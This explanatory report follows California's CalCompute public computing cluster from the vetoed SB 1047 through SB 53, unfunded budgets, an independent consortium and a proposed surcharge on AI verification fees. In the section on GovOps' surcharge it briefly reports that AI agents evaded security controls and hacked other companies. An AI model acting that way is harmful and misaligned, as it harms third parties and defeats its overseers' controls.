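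Newsom asked the three to analyse the most advanced models, their capabilities and their risks. Public computing was not part of their work as announced, although Chayes spoke of the need to "foster academic research". Their work did not replace that of the consortium, which would have had to estimate the cost of a cluster and recommend who could use it. In December they published a progress note, *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2024), and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) released their final report the following June.

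### What CalCompute lost

The veto ended the legal mandate to plan CalCompute, so GovOps no longer had to convene a consortium or deliver a report by 1 January 2026. The University of California also lost a clause allowing it to take donations for the cluster. The cluster did not exist at the time of the veto. The Legislature had not set aside any money for it, the university had not agreed to provide a site, and the state had not bought any machines.

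If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the CalCompute section would still have needed an appropriation to take effect. But it would have stayed in the Government Code, and a single line in any later budget could have activated it. After the veto, CalCompute's supporters needed a new law as well as the money.

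## CalCompute in SB 53 and the search for funding, 2025 to 2026

Wiener brought CalCompute back in early 2025 in a new bill, SB 53. The March version contained only the CalCompute section and protections for employees of AI companies who report dangers, which was close to the narrower bill the Electronic Frontier Foundation had requested a year earlier. SB 53 expanded into an AI safety bill over the summer, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law added CalCompute to the Government Code but did not fund it.

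### How SB 53 became a safety law

Wiener presumably held back new safety rules until Newsom's expert group finished its work. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in June. Its executive summary offers a policy framework for frontier AI (the most capable models) that would let California keep supporting the technology while addressing "substantial risks".

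Public computing does not seem to have been among the group's main recommendations. SB 53's opening findings credit the group with "sound principles" and then discuss transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting. Newsom later summarised the report in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) as advice on evidence-based policy and on balancing transparency, safety and trust with innovation. Neither summary mentions a public cluster. The CalCompute section did not come from the report, because an early draft from the California Legislature (2025) already contained its list of required analyses and its 2027 deadline.

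Wiener added safety rules in July. California State Assembly staff called the result "narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "light-touch", relying on transparency to hold developers accountable. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its duty to take reasonable care against critical harm.

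CalCompute was again a minor section in a bill about large developers, and Newsom again had to accept or reject the bill as a whole. This time he signed it, but his signature is weak evidence of what he thought of the cluster, because the section committed the state to nothing until somebody funded it.

### What changed in the section

The enacted section, 11546.8, repeats most of the vetoed text nearly word for word. The copy on Counsel Stack, a legal reference site, keeps the consortium within GovOps, the preference for the University of California as host, the requirement for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the seven elements of the consortium's report. The university may still take private donations if it becomes the host. The main differences concern the consortium.

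| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 14, from five categories without quotas | 14: four from universities and national laboratories, three from labour, three from public interest groups, four technical experts |
| Appointing officials | Secretary of Government Operations (eight), Speaker of the Assembly (three), President pro Tem of the Senate (three) | Secretary (eight), Speaker (three), Senate Rules Committee (three) |
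| Pay | No rule | None, apart from expenses |
| End of the consortium | No rule | Dissolves when the Legislature receives its report |
| Report due | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Condition for taking effect | Appropriation in a budget act | Appropriation in a budget act "or other measure" |

The quotas in SB 53 are an improvement. The bill removes state agency staff as a category and ties each remaining category to an appointing official. The secretary chooses the academics and technical experts, the Speaker chooses the labour members, and the Senate Rules Committee chooses the ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest members. The administration still appoints a majority, eight of the 14 members.

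Unpaid service makes the consortium cheaper to run, but it favours people whose employers will let them do the work on salaried time. For the technical seats, those could be engineers at cloud or AI companies. The section still has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own and no limit on donations.

After the consortium dissolves, the section requires no one to answer legislators' questions about the design or update the cost estimate. The estimate could soon be out of date because chip prices and AI workloads change quickly.

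The words "or other measure" may turn out to be the most useful change. They let the Legislature activate CalCompute through any bill that appropriates money for it, so supporters do not have to secure funding in the budget act. But in practice the new deadline again left six months for the work, because SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and the next regular budget began on 1 July.

### The $2.5 million that did not arrive

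In 2025, Assembly staff reported GovOps' estimate that the consortium's work under the redesigned section would cost $2.5 million. The cost of building and running a cluster remained unknown. In 2024, the Department of Technology had estimated that the earlier design would cost about $7.5 million in the first year alone. GovOps had less to pay for because the consortium's members were unpaid and only had to produce a plan, though they would presumably have relied on paid staff or consultants for the cost analysis and the survey of existing infrastructure.

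SB 53 appropriated no money, and legislators had passed the main 2025–26 budget three months before Newsom signed the bill. They could have added money later in the fiscal year, but the UC Academic Senate's *University Committee on Academic Computing and Communications Meeting Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 24 April, record that "the funding has not yet been appropriated".

The 2026–27 budget included a request to fund a different part of SB 53. The 23 April agenda of the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review describes a proposal for one permanent manager at the Department of Technology and $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants. These workers would review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers every year, assess risks from the models and report to the Legislature. The money could not have activated CalCompute, because section 11546.8 requires an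 appropriation "for the purposes of this section".

The same agenda had three items for GovOps, none for CalCompute. One was a request for $4 million a year for the California Education Learning Lab, which gives grants to college teachers. The Legislative Analyst's Office recommended rejecting it, partly to reduce future deficits, so even modest programmes faced budget pressure.

StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the state had left CalCompute out of the budget during "a May review". This was probably the May Revision, in which the governor updates the January budget proposal. On 28 May, the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review listed five items for GovOps, covering the Learning Lab, a civil rights office, federal grants for job training and data sharing.

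Legislators could still have added the money in the final budget agreement in late June or when they amended it at the end of August. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Agenda* (2026) for 31 August lists several University of California projects among the higher education changes, including $25 million for the Innovative Genomics Institute and $2.5 million for the office of UCLA's chancellor, but not CalCompute. These committee papers are summaries, so the budget act could have funded CalCompute under another heading. StateScoop's account makes that unlikely, because it describes outsiders taking over the consortium's work after the May decision, whereas an appropriation would have legally required GovOps to set up the consortium itself.

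The consortium's cost alone doesn't explain the omission. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) puts total state spending at $351.7 billion, so the consortium would have taken about $7 of every $1 million. The administration may have been more worried that a credible plan for a cluster would lead to a request for far more money, when the state still expected an operating deficit of $8.4 billion in 2029–30. Neither Newsom nor GovOps appears to have given a public reason.

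### A consortium without appointments

A group calling itself the 2026 CalCompute Consortium is now doing some of the work. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that after the funding fell through, an independent community group already working with GovOps had enough contacts to assemble a consortium. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," Romo said. The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities, among them researchers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and the University of Southern California. New York's Empire AI is also taking part.

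This group is not the consortium that SB 53 describes. The secretary, the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee did not appoint its members under section 11546.8, which has no legal effect without an appropriation. The group is also not bound by the law's quotas, which would have given labour three of the 14 seats, and StateScoop names no union among the participants. GovOps' approval gives the group some standing with state officials, but it cannot replace the appointments or the appropriation.

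Romo's group plans to publish a report by 1 January 2027, the date set by the law. The group intends to map which agencies, universities, cities and communities have computing capacity, who still needs it and how they could share it. It is also studying which public benefit programmes use this capacity, and which job training schemes would gain from better access to AI. Romo wants the map to become a permanent service that organisations can consult.

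A map like this would cover the survey of existing infrastructure, which is the first of the law's seven elements, and part of the workforce analysis. It would be useful even without a new cluster, since some machines may sit idle while researchers elsewhere wait for computing time. But legislators deciding whether to build CalCompute would mainly need a cost estimate, a governance plan and rules for choosing users. StateScoop's description of the report includes none of these, except perhaps the rules for choosing users.

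A report will probably arrive on time, but it may not be the one the law calls for. The state's online register of reports owed to the Legislature, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still gives GovOps a due date of 1 January 2027 and showed no filing in August 2026. GovOps could forward the independent group's work, but it has no legal duty to submit anything while the section is unfunded.

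### GovOps' proposal for a surcharge

GovOps endorsed the cluster on 16 November 2026 in a report on strengthening California's AI safety laws, although Newsom's order for the report did not cover public computing. He issued the order in September, after AI agents evaded security controls and hacked other companies. He asked for advice on placing independent verifiers inside AI laboratories, having them check developers' safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report.

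According to StateScoop, GovOps recommended establishing CalCompute as a publicly owned and operated resource. Independent researchers would use it to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. GovOps proposed funding it through a surcharge on the fees AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, the private bodies that will check models under a law Newsom signed in September 2026.

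A surcharge would avoid the earlier worry about donors' influence over the cluster. Companies can't threaten to withhold a compulsory charge or attach conditions to it, so public officials would keep control of the cluster's priorities.

The surcharge's revenue is hard to estimate because the verification market barely exists. GovOps has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria that verifiers must meet, so the surcharge is unlikely to produce money before the second half of that year. Like the developers' fees in SB 1047, it could also conflict with California's rules on taxes. The state could more easily defend the charge as a cost of regulation if the cluster only tested the paying companies' models than if it also supported startups and crop research.

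That would move CalCompute back towards the safety focus of its first draft. Romo supports GovOps' recommendations but wants something broader, and called safety oversight "such a small aspect" of the project. He thinks communities need "some kind of sense of control" over private AI companies, and universities and nonprofits need computing they can afford.

Restricted access to models also limits the safety case for CalCompute. Researchers can run open-weight models on a public cluster, but the most capable models are mostly closed, and outsiders can test those only on their developers' terms. GovOps' proposals for mandatory outside testing would therefore have to become law before CalCompute could do much of the work GovOps has in mind.

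Newsom has not made the cluster a priority. His 2026 press release about the GovOps report, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, opens with state safety standards, emergency shutdowns and limits on AI that designs its own successors. In any case, the next governor, who takes office in January 2027, will largely shape the next budget.

### Computing plans at universities and colleges

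California's public universities and colleges are considering their own data centres. The California Community Colleges, the largest higher education system in the country, have asked the state for $21 million in 2027–28 to develop a more independent AI network, according to *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*, a CalMatters story that KQED republished on 28 November 2026. In their proposal, the colleges promise a service at a "fraction of the cost of commercial solutions". The University of California is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal, and California State University has had "initial conversations" with the other two systems about working together.

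The main purpose of these plans is to provide in-house alternatives to products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Administrators don't want to depend on one vendor, and some technology leaders at the colleges expect to save money and avoid data security risks. They are still using commercial AI, and the University of California announced another deal to give students ChatGPT in the same month. Running a chatbot on an existing open-weight model takes far less computing power than training a large model, so $21 million could pay for a lot of chatbot use but little of what researchers wanted from CalCompute.

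The community colleges' request does not appear to be part of CalCompute. It is for the colleges' own network, and the Legislature could fund it without activating section 11546.8.

According to UC Academic Senate minutes, the University of California's chief information officers were weighing three models for high-performance computing in April: a regional consortium with federal money, CalCompute, and a system led by the university. A couple of campuses were already involved in CalCompute, although many details remained unsettled.

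At the same meeting, Mandy Terrill, who oversees research computing at UC San Francisco, argued that the university should work with industry on AI infrastructure. Terrill suggested that technology companies could build the system and supply processors while the university provided data and training for models. Such a partnership might be the quickest way to get machines running, but under SB 53 it would have to leave CalCompute with a fully owned and hosted platform. If the university led its own system, the state could later build CalCompute around it, since the law already prefers the university as host.
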